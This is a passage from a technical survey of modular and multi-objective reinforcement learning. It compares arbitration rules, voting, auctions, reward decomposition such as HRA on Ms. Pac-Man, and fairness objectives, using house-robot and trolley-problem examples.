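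Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. The sub-agents are the voters, the actions are the candidates, and the arbitrator is the voting system. They list the five conditions that an ideal arbitrator would meet. The last column of this table gives a rule that breaks each one.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
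|---|---|---|
| Universality | The arbitrator can handle any set of sub-agents | Multiplying values, which fails if some are negative |
| Unanimity | If every sub-agent prefers action A, the robot takes A | Picking an action at random |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether action C is available doesn't affect the choice between A and B | Smallest worst loss |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one sub-agent's values changes nothing | Highest total |
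| Non-dictatorship | No sub-agent always gets its way | A fixed ranking of goals |

With three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five. A simple vote illustrates the problem. Suppose the dirt sub-agent ranks the actions north, east, south. The plug sub-agent ranks them east, south, north, and the fire sub-agent ranks them south, north, east. Two of the three prefer north to east, two prefer east to south, and two prefer south to north. Whichever action the arbitrator picks, a majority prefers another. The arbitrator could settle the matter by comparing the strengths of the sub-agents' preferences, but scale invariance rules that out.

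The smallest-worst-loss rule breaks the independence condition because it measures each loss from the sub-agent's best available action. Suppose sub-agent A values actions 1 and 2 at 5 and 3, and sub-agent B values them at 2 and 3. B loses 1 point from action 1 and A loses 2 points from action 2, so the robot takes action 1. Now suppose the robot can also take a third action, which A values at 0 and B at 6. B would now lose 4 points from action 1 and 3 from action 2, so the worst losses from the three actions are 4, 3 and 5. The robot switches to action 2, although both sub-agents value the first two actions the same as before.

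If the sub-agents' values are comparable, multiplying one sub-agent's values by 10 means its goal has become ten times as important, so the designer has no reason to want scale invariance. The highest-total rule meets the other four conditions. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes to combine separately written sub-agents without deciding how much each goal matters, but not for Humphrys, who was happy to put all the sub-agents on one scale because he had to set their relative strengths anyway.

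### Giving the arbitrator its own reward

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship by making the arbitrator a "benevolent dictator" with its own reward, which explicitly specifies the trade-offs between the goals. They left open how it should choose, and Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q. The arbitrator learns which sub-agent to put in charge in each state without using the sub-agents' Q-values, so their scales can't affect it. It also satisfies unanimity, because it always executes some sub-agent's first choice.

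Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit in a 5-by-5 grid with food and a wolf. The food sub-agent received 1 for eating and −0.1 on all other steps. The wolf sub-agent received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 on all other steps. The arbitrator received 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 on all other steps. When they multiplied the wolf sub-agent's rewards by 10, an agent that added the sub-agents' Q-values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

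This shows that Arbi-Q copes with mismatched scales, but the comparison favours it, because the arbitrator learned from the same score that the experimenters used to judge the agents. The adding method had no access to that score and could not correct the scales. Simpkins and Isbell describe the extra reward as a minor drawback, although they admit that it isn't obvious how to write one. They suggest asking why the agent should avoid wolves or eat at all. Here, the answer is to live longer.

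Arbi-Q uses a global reward by design. It closely resembles hierarchical Q-learning, and its arbitrator can again neglect a goal that contributes little to the global reward. If the arbitrator uses the full state, Arbi-Q also saves little memory. With two sub-agents and four actions, the arbitrator's table is half the size of a single learner's. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues) addresses the same problem of combining separately written modules whose reward scales don't match.

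### What normalising does to a rare goal

The arbitrator could also calculate the scales automatically, by dividing each sub-agent's loss by the range or standard deviation of its Q-values. Humphrys considered both methods and rejected them, because a designer could then no longer strengthen a sub-agent by raising its rewards. But the designer can restore the priorities with explicit weights, as developers do when they normalise a language model's rewards.

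A more serious problem arises if the arbitrator normalises separately in each state. In the earlier example with dirt to the north and no fire, the dirt sub-agent would lose 0.64 from going south and the fire sub-agent would lose 0.01 from going north. If these are the only two actions, dividing by each sub-agent's range turns both losses into 1. The fire sub-agent then competes as strongly as it would during a fire, even though it has almost nothing to lose.

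Normalising across all states avoids this, because a sub-agent's losses stay small in states that hardly matter to it. How this affects rare goals depends on the formula. Suppose there are two actions in every state. The dirt sub-agent always has 1 point at stake. The fire sub-agent has 1 point at stake in 1% of states and nothing in the rest. A third sub-agent has a trivial preference, worth 0.001 points, also in 1% of states. The table shows how strongly each competes when it has something at stake.

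| Method | Dirt | Fire | Trivial preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Divide by the range over all states | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation over all states | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal voting budgets, spent in proportion to the stakes | 1 | 100 | 100 |

For the third row, we average the variance between the two actions over all states and take the square root, which gives 0.5 for dirt and 0.05 for fire. For the last row, every sub-agent gets an average of one vote per state. The dirt sub-agent has to spread its votes over every state, while the fire sub-agent can save all its votes for the 1% of states that matter to it.

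The last two methods therefore favour rare goals, whereas a weighted sum tends to lose them. If fires became a hundred times rarer, the fire sub-agent's strength under variance normalisation would rise from 20 to 200. But these methods ignore how important a rare goal is, so the trivial preference competes exactly as strongly as the fire and beats the dirt sub-agent whenever it comes up. To prevent this, a designer has to give the trivial goal a low weight, and so still has to judge how much each goal matters.

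### Voting on runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance normalisation and voting budgets on moral theories instead of household chores. Their agent is unsure which theory is right, so each theory acts as a sub-agent with its own reward. Each theory also has a credence, a number for how much the designer believes in it. They wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the units of its rewards.

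In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At each step, a theory can cast votes from its budget for or against any action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by credence. The theories learn how to use their votes by competing with each other. In variance voting, the agent sets each theory's votes by dividing its Q-values by their standard deviation, calculated over all states as in the table above. The agent then adds up the votes, weighted by credence.

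The test cases are small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman expected that an agent using a good method would divert the trolley more readily as X grows.

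Variance voting took the number of people on the track into account. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of that number, because each theory spent its entire budget on the only decision it faced. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and the number of people the second would endanger was unknown, the theories began to save votes if the first decision had low stakes. Budgets therefore work better over a long series of decisions, which is closer to the house robot's situation.

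A second test added a compromise, which was to divert the trolley towards two people. The agent could also do nothing, or stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. Under the deontological theory, pushing him was four times as bad as diverting the trolley. With Nash voting, the agent almost never chose the compromise and instead took the option ranked highest by the theory with the higher credence. With variance voting, it chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

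Variance voting failed a third test, which added a "doomsday" action that both theories strongly opposed.

| | Divert towards 1 person | Let it hit X people | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but having it as an option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. We can see why by calculating the standard deviations from this one decision, with X = 10 and a credence of 60% in the utilitarian theory. Without doomsday, each theory's preference between the first two actions has a strength of 2 after normalising, so the utilitarian theory wins by 1.2 to 0.8. With doomsday, the utilitarian theory's standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 139, and the strength of its preference falls to 0.065. The strength of the deontological theory's preference falls only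 to 0.22, so that theory now wins by 0.089 to 0.039.

A house robot could have the same problem. If its fire sub-agent regards one available action, such as blocking the only exit, as catastrophic, that action inflates the sub-agent's standard deviation and weakens its influence on every other choice, even though no sub-agent would propose blocking the exit. Nash voting did not have this problem in the trolley test, but it was often hard to train to a stable result. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn that a theory might learn to create emergencies for its rivals so that they use up their votes.

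These experiments show clearly how the voting rules behave, but they involve only two theories and a handful of decisions. Variance voting also brings back a global reward. Once the standard deviations settle, it adds Q-values with fixed weights that it has chosen automatically, so by Russell and Zimdars's result it matches a single learner with a weighted-sum reward. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend adding the rewards of theories that are comparable and voting only between those that aren't.

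### Why a sub-agent would exaggerate

In W-learning, a sub-agent can't choose its W-value, because the algorithm calculates it from measured losses. If sub-agents could instead learn which bid brought them the most reward, they would all bid as high as possible, since they would give up nothing by winning. Humphrys saw this danger and wanted something like an economy, in which sub-agents have limited spending power.

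A second-price auction removes the incentive to exaggerate when two sub-agents compete for one action. The higher bidder wins and gives up reward equal to the loser's bid. In the earlier example, the fire sub-agent would lose 0.4 without control and the dirt sub-agent would lose 0.144. If each bids the amount it would lose, the fire sub-agent wins and gives up 0.144. Bidding 0.9 would gain it nothing, because the amount it gives up depends only on the other bid. If the dirt sub-agent bid 0.5 to win, it would give up 0.4 to avoid losing 0.144.

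However, each sub-agent's honest bid is still in its own units. If the designer multiplies the dirt sub-agent's rewards by 10, its honest bid becomes 1.44 and it wins. The auction prevents lying, but the designer still sets how much dirt matters compared with fire by choosing the scale of each sub-agent's rewards.

With three or more sub-agents, even honest bidding is harder to secure. Suppose two sub-agents both want to go north and would each lose 0.3 otherwise, while a third would lose 0.2 unless the robot goes east. Each of the first two would prefer the other to win and pay the 0.2. If both therefore bid too low, the robot goes east. More elaborate payments can fix this, but they limit which rule the arbitrator can use. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three options and people may value them in any way, payments can make honest bidding the best strategy only for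 rules that maximise a weighted total, possibly with fixed bonuses for some options. This excludes the smallest-worst-loss rule. A designer who wants sub-agents to choose their own bids and always bid honestly may therefore have to go back to a weighted sum.

### Internal markets

In 1996, the computer scientist Eric Baum proposed a market inside a single agent, which he called an economy of mind. As Humphrys describes it, each trader is a simple rule that proposes an action under certain conditions. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and acts, then collects any reward from its action plus the next winner's bid. Rules that pay more than they earn go bankrupt and disappear, and new ones can enter. In a typical run, between 20 and 250 rules were active at a time.

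All the rules in Baum's market serve one goal, so its income comes from one reward. The bids are estimates of how much of that reward a rule can bring in, which makes them more like Q-values than W-values. Humphrys considered extending the market to sub-agents with different goals, but saw that if only the winner gets paid, a sub-agent gains nothing when another one's action happens to help it. The robot would then have no reason to look for small diversions that serve two goals. He suggested letting every sub-agent profit from a useful action, whichever one proposed it.

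Chang, Kaushik and colleagues developed a similar market in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using second-price auctions. Each sub-agent controls one action and bids for the right to act in the current state. The winner collects the reward for its action and then, in effect, sells the new state to the next winner. In the earlier waterhole example, drinking is worth 10, so a sub-agent will bid up to 10 for the chance to drink. With γ = 0.6, the sub-agent that brings the animal to the water can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the one that makes the step before that can expect 3.6. These are the same values Q-learning produced.

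However, the second price can make a step seem worth less than it is. If the second-highest bid at the water is only 4, the seller receives 4 instead of 10, and the step that leads there seems to be worth 2.4 instead of 6. Chang and colleagues solve this by duplicating every sub-agent, so that the two highest bids are equal.

One attraction of such markets is that a problem should change only the decisions responsible for it. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Kaushik, Levine and colleagues give the example of a burrito business whose customers fall ill because a supplier delivered contaminated meat. The staff should stop adding the meat, but they have no reason to change how they heat the tortillas.

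Chang and colleagues' market decentralises the decisions but not the goal, because all the money comes from one global reward. If putting out fires earns little of that reward, no sub-agent can earn enough to keep doing it. Such a market may be a good way to learn, but it protects a minority goal no better than a single learner does.

### Budgets for separate goals

Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2024) avoid a global reward in *Auction-Based Scheduling*. Each goal has its own policy with a limited budget, and the policies bid at every step for the right to choose the action. The goals are conditions that the agent either meets or fails, such as reaching a certain place, so there are no reward sizes to compare. The outcome depends on how the designer divides the initial budget.

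Suppose the winner of each auction pays its bid to the loser, and a fire policy has to control the robot for at least one of the next two steps. It can guarantee this if it starts with slightly more than a quarter of the total budget. It bids a quarter in the first auction. If it loses, the other policy must have paid it at least a quarter, so it now has more than half the total budget and can win the second auction. By the same reasoning, a policy that needs at least one of the next ten steps can guarantee it with just over 1/1,024 of the budget.

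Unlike a weight in a sum, this guarantee protects a minority goal whatever the other policies' goals are. If a cleaning policy also needs one of the two steps, any division that gives each policy more than a quarter will satisfy both, so the designer doesn't need an exact exchange rate between dirt and fire. But if each policy needs both steps, no division can satisfy both policies, and the designer has to decide which goal to give up. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can predict when its chances will come. A fire policy that has spent its money before an unexpected fire starts may be unable to respond.

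*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) also gives each objective its own bidding policy, and is meant for agents whose objectives change while they are running. In systems like these, the designer can add a goal without rewriting a common score, but still has to decide how much bidding power to give it.

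## What goes wrong when each sub-agent plans as if it alone had control?

Whether sub-agents add their values, compare losses or bid, the result depends on how well they predict the rewards they can still get after letting another sub-agent choose the action. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates these rewards when several sub-agents share a body. Its update uses the value of the sub-agent's best next action, max Qᵢ(y,b), which assumes that the same sub-agent will choose every later action. This is accurate when one sub-agent controls the body alone, but when several share it, a rival may choose the next action and the one after that. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided ordinary Q-learning in their trolley experiments because its updates would have been "unrealistically optimistic".

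### Three goals at a junction

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with dead ends one step to the north, east and west, each with a one-off reward of 1. A wall blocks the south, so trying to go south is the same as waiting. Each reward has its own sub-agent, and γ is 0.9.

If the robot goes north, the north sub-agent receives 1. The other two each expect to return to the junction on the second step and reach their own reward on the third, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62. If the robot waits, each sub-agent expects to collect its reward on the next step, which is worth 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Waiting has the higher total, so the robot waits. The values are the same at every step, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

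Any one of the three sub-agents could get its 0.9 if it had control, but they can't all get it. The robot's best plan is to visit the dead ends in turn, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47. Waiting for one step first reduces this to 2.22.

The smallest-worst-loss rule also waits if it considers every action. Each sub-agent loses 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 by waiting, while going north makes the other two lose 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 each. This rule is more prone to the error than the highest-total rule. With only two of the rewards present, the highest-total rule moves, because 1.81 is slightly more than 1.8. The smallest-worst-loss rule still waits for any γ between 0 and 1, because 1 − γ is less than 1 − γ². Since the house robot can stay put, the junction gives some reason to doubt Humphrys's prediction that this rule would beat Negotiated W-learning.

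A rule that selects only from the sub-agents' proposed actions will make the robot move, because no sub-agent proposes waiting. W-learning sends the robot to one of the rewards, then back to the junction and on to the others.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same layout and calls the junction an attractor, which it defines as a state where the highest total for any one action is less than γ times the sum of the sub-agents' separate best values. At the junction, the highest total is 2.62, which is less than 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The paper proves that if a robot using the highest-total rule can stay in a state, it prefers to do so exactly when that state is an attractor.

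The problem resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. Tossing a coin would save the donkey, since its options are equally good, but the robot at the junction calculates that waiting is strictly better than heading for either goal. The robot could also get stuck while moving, by wandering indefinitely among several attractors without reaching any goal.

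Some problems have no attractors, such as scheduling, where working on one task leaves the others no worse off than doing nothing would. Navigation can have them because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Laroche and colleagues prove that a low enough discount factor, γ, still prevents attractors if the robot can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four actions, γ must be at most 1/3. With three rewards and a wall, as at the junction, 1/2 is low enough. The homeostasis experiment with four needs also added separately learned Q-values, but its discount factor of 0.5 probably limited the damage. But a low discount factor makes the robot short-sighted.

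### When a small delay costs everything

Restricting the robot to proposed actions gets it moving, but the sub-agents' values are still wrong, which can make the robot miss a goal. Suppose the rewards to the north and west are now fires, each worth 1, which the robot must reach within three steps. The reward to the east is dirt worth 1.1, which has no deadline. The robot can put out both fires only if it goes to one of them immediately.

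If the robot goes for the dirt first, each fire sub-agent expects to reach its fire on the third step, just in time, and so calculates a loss of 0.19. If the robot goes to a fire first, the dirt sub-agent loses 1.1 × 0.19 = 0.209. The dirt sub-agent has the larger loss, so it wins under W-learning. The robot collects the dirt, returns to the junction and has time to reach only one fire.

This earns 1.1 + 0.81 = 1.91, compared with 1 + 0.81 + 0.72 = 2.53 for putting out both fires and then collecting the dirt. Each fire sub-agent was right that it could wait if it had control afterwards, but neither sub-agent's loss included the risk that both fires would need the same last step. W-learning's measured losses have the same flaw, because they assume that the loser takes control on the next step.

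### Learning the value of what the robot actually does

In the same year, two papers proposed a similar repair. In the design described by Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the arbitrator uses the highest-total rule, but each sub-agent learns by Sarsa, so its correction uses the action a′ that the whole robot takes next:

Qᵢ(x,a) ← (1 − α)·Qᵢ(x,a) + α·(rᵢ + γ·Qᵢ(y,a′))

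Suppose the robot has the faulty values from the junction and waits once. With α = 1, each sub-agent's value for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the robot's next action is to wait again. The total for waiting falls to 2.43, less than the 2.62 for going north, so the robot moves. The table shows the values after learning has settled if the robot visits north, east and west in that order.

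| Sub-agent | Go north, Q-learning | Wait, Q-learning | Go north, Sarsa | Wait, Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| East | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| West | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Total | 2.62 | 2.7 | 2.47 | 2.22 |

Adding up the sub-agents' corrections shows why this works. With Q-learning, the future part of the sum is γ·Σᵢ max Qᵢ(y,b), because each sub-agent uses the action with its own highest value. With Sarsa, it is γ·Σᵢ Qᵢ(y,a′), because they all use the action a′ that the arbitrator picks. Since a′ has the highest total value, this equals γ·max Σᵢ Qᵢ(y,b), which a single Q-learner would use if it received the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars therefore show that the robot reaches the best policy for the summed reward when its sub-agents use Sarsa, but not when they use Q-learning.

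This result holds only under several conditions. The rewards must be on comparable scales, as Simpkins and Isbell note, and the sub-agents must share a discount factor. Each sub-agent's weight in the total must stay fixed. Random exploration must fade away, or the sub-agents will learn the value of a policy that includes it. Each sub-agent must also observe the full state, including the parts that matter only to the others.

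### What the sub-agents give up

The last condition is the most demanding. In the Sarsa columns, going north is worth 0.66 to the west sub-agent because the robot will visit the east first. Without the reward in the east, going north would be worth 0.81. The west sub-agent therefore needs information about the east reward, although it gains nothing from that reward. Likewise, the house robot's dirt sub-agent would have to sense smoke, because a fire changes where the robot goes next. If all five of the house robot's original sub-agents used the full state, together they would have about 54 million values to learn instead of 990. A single learner would have 10.8 million.

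The sub-agents also become harder to reuse. When a designer adds a goal or adjusts one sub-agent's strength, the robot's behaviour changes and every existing sub-agent's values become out of date. Humphrys's genetic search could reuse the same Q-values only because each sub-agent had learned them as if it were alone.

More importantly for a minority goal, the repair restores the trade-offs of a single reward. For example, the robot that had to choose between cleaning and patrolling for fires will again never patrol. The proof also relies on adding the values, and there is no matching guarantee for the smallest-worst-loss rule.

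Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, give up the guarantee to get smaller problems. They point out that policies optimised separately may not work well when merged, so their sub-agents learn while the robot is pursuing all its goals. Simpkins and Isbell describe this method, called GM-Sarsa, as equivalent to Q-decomposition. Their rabbit-and-wolf test, on a grid of 25 squares, is based on Sprague and Ballard's problem. There are 25³ = 15,625 full states, but each sub-agent tracks only the rabbit and either the food or the wolf, which leaves 625.

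Laroche and colleagues object that a sub-agent with a partial view can't accurately predict the robot's policy, so learning may not converge. For example, the food sub-agent can't see the wolf, so it can only learn the rabbit's average time to reach food across cases with and without a wolf in the way. The approximation can still be useful. Simpkins and Isbell report that GM-Sarsa had already beaten a single learner on the rabbit problem, and that negotiated W-learning had done worse than GM-Sarsa on similar problems. Researchers have also used the method to schedule eye movements and petroleum-industry maintenance.

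### Three assumptions about the next action

Laroche and colleagues call their sub-agents advisors and compare three assumptions an advisor can make about later actions when it computes its values. In egocentric planning, the advisor assumes it will choose them itself, as in Q-learning. In agnostic planning, it assumes the robot will act at random. In empathic planning, it uses the robot's actual policy, as in Q-decomposition.

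| Planning | Value of moving at the junction | Value of waiting | Result in Pac-Boy with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 2.62 | 2.70 | Went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| Agnostic | 1.67 | 1.46 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic | 2.47 | 2.22 | Near-optimal |

In agnostic planning, every advisor assumes that the robot will act at random. Because they all assume the same policy, their values add up correctly and there are no attractors. But the robot doesn't act at random, so the advisors overestimate danger. The robot would refuse to cross a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off.

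Pac-Boy is a small maze game in which the player has 300 steps to collect an average of 37.5 fruits while two ghosts move at random. Collecting a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit advisor tracks only the player's position, which has 76 possible values, and each ghost advisor tracks only the positions of the player and one ghost, which have 76² = 5,776 combinations. Empathic planning has no guarantee here because the advisors don't observe the full state, but it learned a near-optimal policy within 200,000 steps. A single deep Q-network remained far from optimal.

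Egocentric planning also did very well when Laroche and colleagues lowered γ to 0.4. It learned slightly faster than empathic planning and finished games about 20 steps sooner, because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. However, a fruit five steps away is then worth only 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, so noise in the rewards can easily hide it. With noise added, empathic planning outperformed this version even when empathic planning had 100 times the noise variance.

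### A wrong value that is easier to learn

Another experiment in the same paper shows why a designer might accept the planning error. Laroche and colleagues placed five fruits on a 5-by-5 grid and trained neural networks to predict the value of each state from 1,000 correct examples. Calculating the optimal value requires finding the best of 120 possible orders in which to visit the fruits, while the egocentric value requires only the distance to each fruit. The optimal values led to much better play when predictions were perfect, but the egocentric values did better with the trained networks because they were much easier to learn. Giving the network a separate output for each fruit made learning even faster.

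van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built a larger system on this idea. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) splits a game's reward into parts, learns a separate set of Q-values for each part and adds them. Each set is called a head, since the heads can share the lower layers of one network. In a test with fruit on a 10-by-10 grid, HRA clearly outperformed a deep Q-network with an identical network, which is good evidence that splitting the reward helped. It did best with agnostic values. Removing the inputs that were irrelevant to each head improved HRA further, but the same change made the deep Q-network worse.

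The best-known result comes from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids four ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues measured scores both when play began at the game's usual start and when it began at random points taken from a human's games.

| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
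| A3C, a single learner, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA had a lot of built-in knowledge. The designers extracted the position of every object from the screen and gave each object its own reward. HRA used close to 1,800 separate value functions to learn how to reach each place in the maze, rather than learning the value of each pellet directly. It multiplied these values by the points for whatever object was there, or by −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. Each function had about 1,000 states, compared with roughly 10⁷⁷ for the whole game, so HRA could store each one in a table. A3C received the object positions but none of the other built-in knowledge, and trained on about five times as many frames. The scores therefore show how powerful reward splitting and prior knowledge were together, but not how much each contributed.

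HRA also reached the maximum score of 999,990, but only with an extra component that memorised successful sequences of actions and repeated them. This worked because the game behaves identically every time from the same start. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the component doesn't generalise.

An early version of HRA had a problem similar to losing a minority goal. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because it had trouble finishing levels. A pellet is worth 10 points, so the last three pellets can favour one direction by at most 30. A ghost's value ranged from 0 to 1 before HRA multiplied it by −1,000, so a difference of just over 0.03 between two directions outweighed all three pellets. As HRA got better at predicting ghosts, it avoided them more and finished fewer levels. The pellet values were accurate throughout, but the ghost values outweighed them when HRA added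 everything up.

Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined values of the scoring objects to between 0 and 1 at each step and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. The last pellet then had as much influence as a full maze of pellets. Rescaling at every step can give a trivial preference too much influence, but here the last pellets mattered because eating them opens the next level.

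### Splitting the predictions but not the control

Most recent work on splitting values inside one agent avoids the planning error by using a single policy. It uses actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their value. The designer splits only the critic, with one prediction for each part of the reward. All the predictions are about the same actor's behaviour, so none is calculated as if its own goal alone would control the agent.

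In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) adapted a standard actor-critic algorithm in this way. Performance stayed about the same, but a designer could inspect the separate predictions to find out why an agent had failed. This suggests that splitting predictions doesn't improve learning by itself, and that HRA's large gains depended on the smaller problems it created.

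*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point when it applies HRA's idea to a robot's critic, with one head for the task and another for grasping. It states that splitting the reward helps if each part depends on a small set of state variables that the other parts mostly don't use. The house robot's goals roughly fit this, since putting out a fire has little to do with dirt. But predicting when the robot will reach the fire may still require knowing about the dirt.

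*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) replaces a critic for a whole sequence of goals with a sum of predictions for individual goals. The sum is exact if the rewards are additive and the agent can reach each goal independently of the others. Two fires that need the same last step would not be independent.

A split critic also lets a designer choose which goals take priority when they conflict during learning. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), each part of the reward produces its own change to the actor's parameters. If two changes oppose each other, the algorithm removes the part of the lower-priority change that works against the higher-priority one. This protects a rare goal if the designer ranks it highly, but can hold it back otherwise.

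The effect of splitting is hard to measure unless everything else stays the same. *VaDar* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot with a task reward and a safety reward. The baseline has the same rewards, network sizes and number of training steps, but adds the two rewards before learning their value, while VaDar combines them afterwards. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment had no such comparison.

### Bidding with rivals in mind

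*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* keeps competing policies and tries to correct their expectations. Its example is a robot that brings food to cats in a shelter, with one policy per cat. The policies train together, and each learns what to do and how much to bid for control over the next few steps. A policy's reward falls in proportion to its bid, which discourages it from bidding high when little is at stake.

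The paper defines a policy's control gain as the value of winning the auction minus the value of losing it. This resembles the loss in W-learning, but the value of losing accounts for how the other policies will act and bid in later auctions. In the example with two fires, one fire's policy could learn that if it lets the robot collect the dirt, it will probably have to compete with the other fire's policy for the last step, so it could bid more at the start. If two cats are close together, their policies have little reason to compete, because feeding one brings the robot near the other.

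Under certain assumptions, when only the winner pays, the policy with the largest control gain wins if its lead is large enough. When all the policies pay, it is no longer certain to win. With three or more policies whose two largest gains are 0.4 and 0.144, its probability of winning is 1 − 0.144/(2 × 0.4) = 0.82.

As in Q-decomposition, better predictions require more information, so every policy observes all the current goals. A network component compresses the goals into a fixed-size summary, which lets the policies handle more goals than they trained with. When the goals are all the same type, such as reaching a cat, the designer can add a copy of the policy for each new goal without retraining. The method scored substantially higher than single policies on two Atari games and a grid version of the cat shelter, even when the single policies received extra rewards for getting closer to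 their goals. Those scores were totals over all the goals, so a policy for one remote cat could have lost every auction without lowering the score much.

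## When is a centralised design better than a decentralised one?

Most of the single learners described so far maximised a sum of rewards, so when one of them neglected a small goal, the cause could have been either central control or the summing of rewards. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery company whose learning system increases total deliveries while service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the weights on those places, the system starts to neglect others. One remedy is to keep a single learner but change what it maximises.

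### Objectives that favour balance

Suppose the house robot can follow four policies, whose average returns for (cleaning, fire safety) are A = (40,2), B = (26,8), C = (20,10) and D = (12,11). The table shows each policy's score under five objectives. Vᵢ is the return for goal i, V₍₁₎ is the lowest return, V₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and so on.

| Objective | The learner maximises | Scores of A, B, C, D | Choice |
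|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ | 42, 34, 30, 23 | A |
| Nash welfare | (V₁ · V₂ · … · Vₙ)^(1/n) | 8.9, 14.4, 14.1, 11.5 | B |
| Generalised Gini welfare | ω₁V₍₁₎ + ω₂V₍₂₎ + … + ωₙV₍ₙ₎ | 9.6, 11.6, 12.0, 11.2 | C |
| Max-min | minᵢ Vᵢ | 2, 8, 10, 11 | D |
| Floor | V₁, provided that V₂ ≥ 5 | not allowed, 26, 20, 12 | B |

Gini welfare is a weighted sum in which each goal's weight depends on how well that goal is served relative to the others. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) requires the weights to decrease from the worst-served goal to the best-served, so the worst-served goal always gets the largest weight. The table uses 0.8 for the worse-served goal and 0.2 for the other.

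An ordinary weighted sum could also select any of these four policies. For example, it would select B if fire safety counted between 2.3 and 3 times as much as cleaning. But the designer would have to find a weight in that range, and it might be wrong in another house.

Gini welfare and max-min still require comparable units. If we multiply every fire-safety return by 10, both switch to policy B. Nash welfare chooses B either way, because multiplying one goal's returns multiplies every policy's product of returns by the same factor. Fan and colleagues tested this with an agent that collected gold, gems and swords. With a weighted sum, the agent tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, the agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximised Nash welfare kept a similar balance in both cases.

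### What happens when the small goal gets rarer

The patrolling robot shows how differently these objectives treat a rare goal. If it patrols for a fraction f of its time, it earns 0.2(1 − f) points per step from cleaning and 0.1f from catching fires. If fires become ten times rarer, it earns only 0.01f from catching them. The table shows the best f for each objective when the learner applies it to average returns.

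| Objective | A catch every 1,000 patrol steps | A catch every 10,000 patrol steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0% |
| Nash welfare | 50% | 50% |
| Gini welfare, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 67% | 0% |
| Max-min | 67% | 95% |
| Floor: catch half the fires | 50% | 50% |

Max-min makes the two returns equal, so the robot spends more time on fires as they become rarer and eventually hardly cleans. Under Gini welfare, the robot drops the fire goal once cleaning earns more than four times as much per step as patrolling, because the larger weight is only four times the smaller one.

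Nash welfare maximises the product of the two goals' rewards, which is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the share of time spent patrolling. The product is largest when f is one half, whatever the rewards are. This protects the rare goal, but it would also give a trivial goal half the robot's time. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If cleaning counted as three identical goals, patrolling's share would fall to a quarter.

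A floor is the only one of these objectives that lets the owner specify what they want from the rare goal. But the owner has to set the floor at a level the robot can reach, and the robot has no reason to exceed it if that would mean less cleaning.

### How a floor turns into a changing weight

The usual way to enforce a floor d on V₂, as described in *Saute RL* (2022), is to maximise

V₁ + λ(V₂ − d)

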